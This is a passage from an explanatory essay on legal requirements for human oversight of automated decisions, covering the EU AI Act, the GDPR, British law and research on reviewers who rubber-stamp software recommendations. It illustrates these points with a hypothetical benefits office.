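The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk systems, which include some used in public administration, hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

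Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify both. The log therefore shows who verified the match, but not how carefully they checked it. Uber's procedure also required two people to agree, but that didn't satisfy the appeal court.

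*Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) says most global companies have until December 2027 to comply with the oversight duties, so courts may not interpret "effectively" for some time. Standards bodies are still working out how to test whether oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that organisations devise afterwards.

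Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act set different tests. As worded, Article 22 concerns whether a human was present in the decision process, so someone who approves decisions without thinking could satisfy it. Article 14 concerns whether the human was an effective overseer. They conclude that a well-prepared person who can step in when needed may protect people better than one who must approve everything.

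This is a fair reading of the wording, but regulators and the Amsterdam appeal court have required more than a human's presence under Article 22. Article 22 still differs from Article 14 because it concerns the decision about a particular person rather than the risks of a system. If Nadia checked a random sample of claims each month, she could reasonably argue that she was overseeing the software effectively. But a claimant outside her sample could still complain that nobody had considered the facts of his claim, and excellent results from the sample would not rebut that complaint.

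### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the idea behind the EU guidelines into statute. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that British organisations can now justify automated decisions by their "legitimate interests", which EU law doesn't allow. In return, they must provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decisions and letting them obtain a human review.

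This makes it less tempting to pretend that a human made the first decision. It also relies more on the later review, and a complaints reviewer can rubber-stamp the original refusal just as easily as an officer can rubber-stamp a recommendation. A claimant who asks for a human review and gets the same answer a minute later will want to know whether anybody read what he wrote.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on regulating AI. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on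 that view in the time available.

The committee's standard of independence would be hard to meet if the officer saw "refuse: income too high" before opening the file. She might reach the same view anyway, but the office would struggle to prove it unless she had recorded her own decision before seeing the AI's output. The committee also recommends that the government introduce an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but these recommendations are not law.

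Political leaders have made much broader statements. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Britain also wants independent checks, but neither statement specifies what evidence would show that a human was in control.

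### Who takes the blame

A law that requires a human reviewer also creates someone who can be blamed when the system fails. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person who barely controlled the system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators attracted much of the blame even though a control-room light had led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

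The benefits officer could easily end up in a similar position. Her manager chose the software, the supplier knew it misread irregular earnings, and someone else set her quota. But only her name appears beside the refusal, and the office may have put it there to comply with the law.

Data protection law directs the penalty at the organisation, so Uber had to pay rather than its employees in Kraków. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone. It cites a warning from the researchers Green and Wagner that reviewers can be blamed for harm caused by poor design or by the choice to use an algorithm at all. None of this prevents an employer from disciplining the reviewer.

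Fear of blame can also make the review worse. When public employment services in Poland introduced an algorithm, staff received a handbook warning that the system recorded any change they made. According to the Dutch draft, they rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. A low override rate in such an office may reflect reviewers' fear rather than their agreement. Trying to get better evidence by logging each reviewer's decisions in more detail also gives reviewers more to worry about.

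The draft says reviewers should be free to override the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, but it also accepts that incorrect decisions may have consequences for them. These positions are hard to reconcile. An office could come close to satisfying both by using individual results for training and disciplining only people who plainly don't read the files. It should also examine wrong approvals as closely as wrong overrides, so that agreeing with the software is no safer for reviewers than disagreeing.

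### Should institutions prove that oversight works?

Ben Green goes further and questions the requirement itself. His 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviews 41 policies. In Crick's summary, these policies often assume that people can provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide reliably. They may also give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. An official who worries that benefits software is unfair might approve it because an officer will check every refusal. If the officer then misses most of the errors, the promise of human oversight has helped put a bad system into use.

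Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an agency may not have to prove anything about its reviewers until a claimant or regulator challenges it, and by then it may have refused thousands of people.

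One reply to Green is that human oversight sometimes works. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many of the faulty risk scores, though nobody had warned them about the fault. This example challenges the claim that oversight rarely works, but not Green's proposal, since a county with workers like these could pass Green's test.

A better objection is that there are other reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Crick cites work by Crootof and others, who distinguish several roles for humans in automated systems, such as correcting mistakes, justifying results, being accountable and creating friction. An officer who catches few errors may still be the only person who can explain a refusal to a claimant. That is a good reason to employ her, but it doesn't excuse an office that has told the public she is there to catch errors.

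Proof also takes time and money. Langer and colleagues point out that small organisations may lack the staff for compliance work. Waiting can harm claimants too. If officers on their own make 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims a month and the software makes 20, each month of delay leaves 30 more people with a wrong decision. The Dutch draft likewise warns that human decisions are not always better. But an office could find out whether its officers notice the software's mistakes without waiting years, by testing them on a few hundred old claims with known answers before the software handles any new ones. Green's proposal seems reasonable if the amount of proof depends on what is at stake.

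### The officer's approval in court

In the claimant's case against the benefits office, the judge would probably first consider the officer's authority to override the software. The "reject" button works and her contract lets her use it, but the judge should also ask what happens when she does. Having to fill in a two-page form would discourage overrides, and a manager who complains about every one would discourage them more. Tom, whose manager told him to follow the software, would fail this test however much time he had.

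The judge would then ask what information she could use. If her screen showed only the recommendation and a one-line reason, she could not assess the claim. The payslips would help, but the guidelines require a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which can be more than she needs to judge the file honestly. The careful officer with outdated income records did decide her claims, but a court could still find her involvement inadequate if she could not contact claimants or add new information.

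The Dutch regulator declines to set a minimum time because the time needed depends on the decision. The 41 seconds might be enough for a single payslip far above the limit, but the office would have to show that she could have taken longer if the claim had needed it.

The office would find it hardest to prove that she had any real influence. After the Uber appeal, it would be unwise for the office to rely on a description of its procedure. It should bring examples of claims in which an officer found something and the result changed, with figures for how often this happens. The judge would need to examine the overrides as well as count them, because Officer B also made 20 that month and chose them without opening a file. An override with a note about back pay and a corrected income figure would be far more convincing.

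If the software had made no mistakes that month, even the most careful officer would have no justified overrides to show. The office could then offer as evidence decisions that she recorded before seeing the recommendations, or her results on planted cases. If it has no such evidence, the claimant has a good chance of winning. But winning may not get him any money, because if he did earn more than the limit, the office can have somebody read his file properly and refuse him again.
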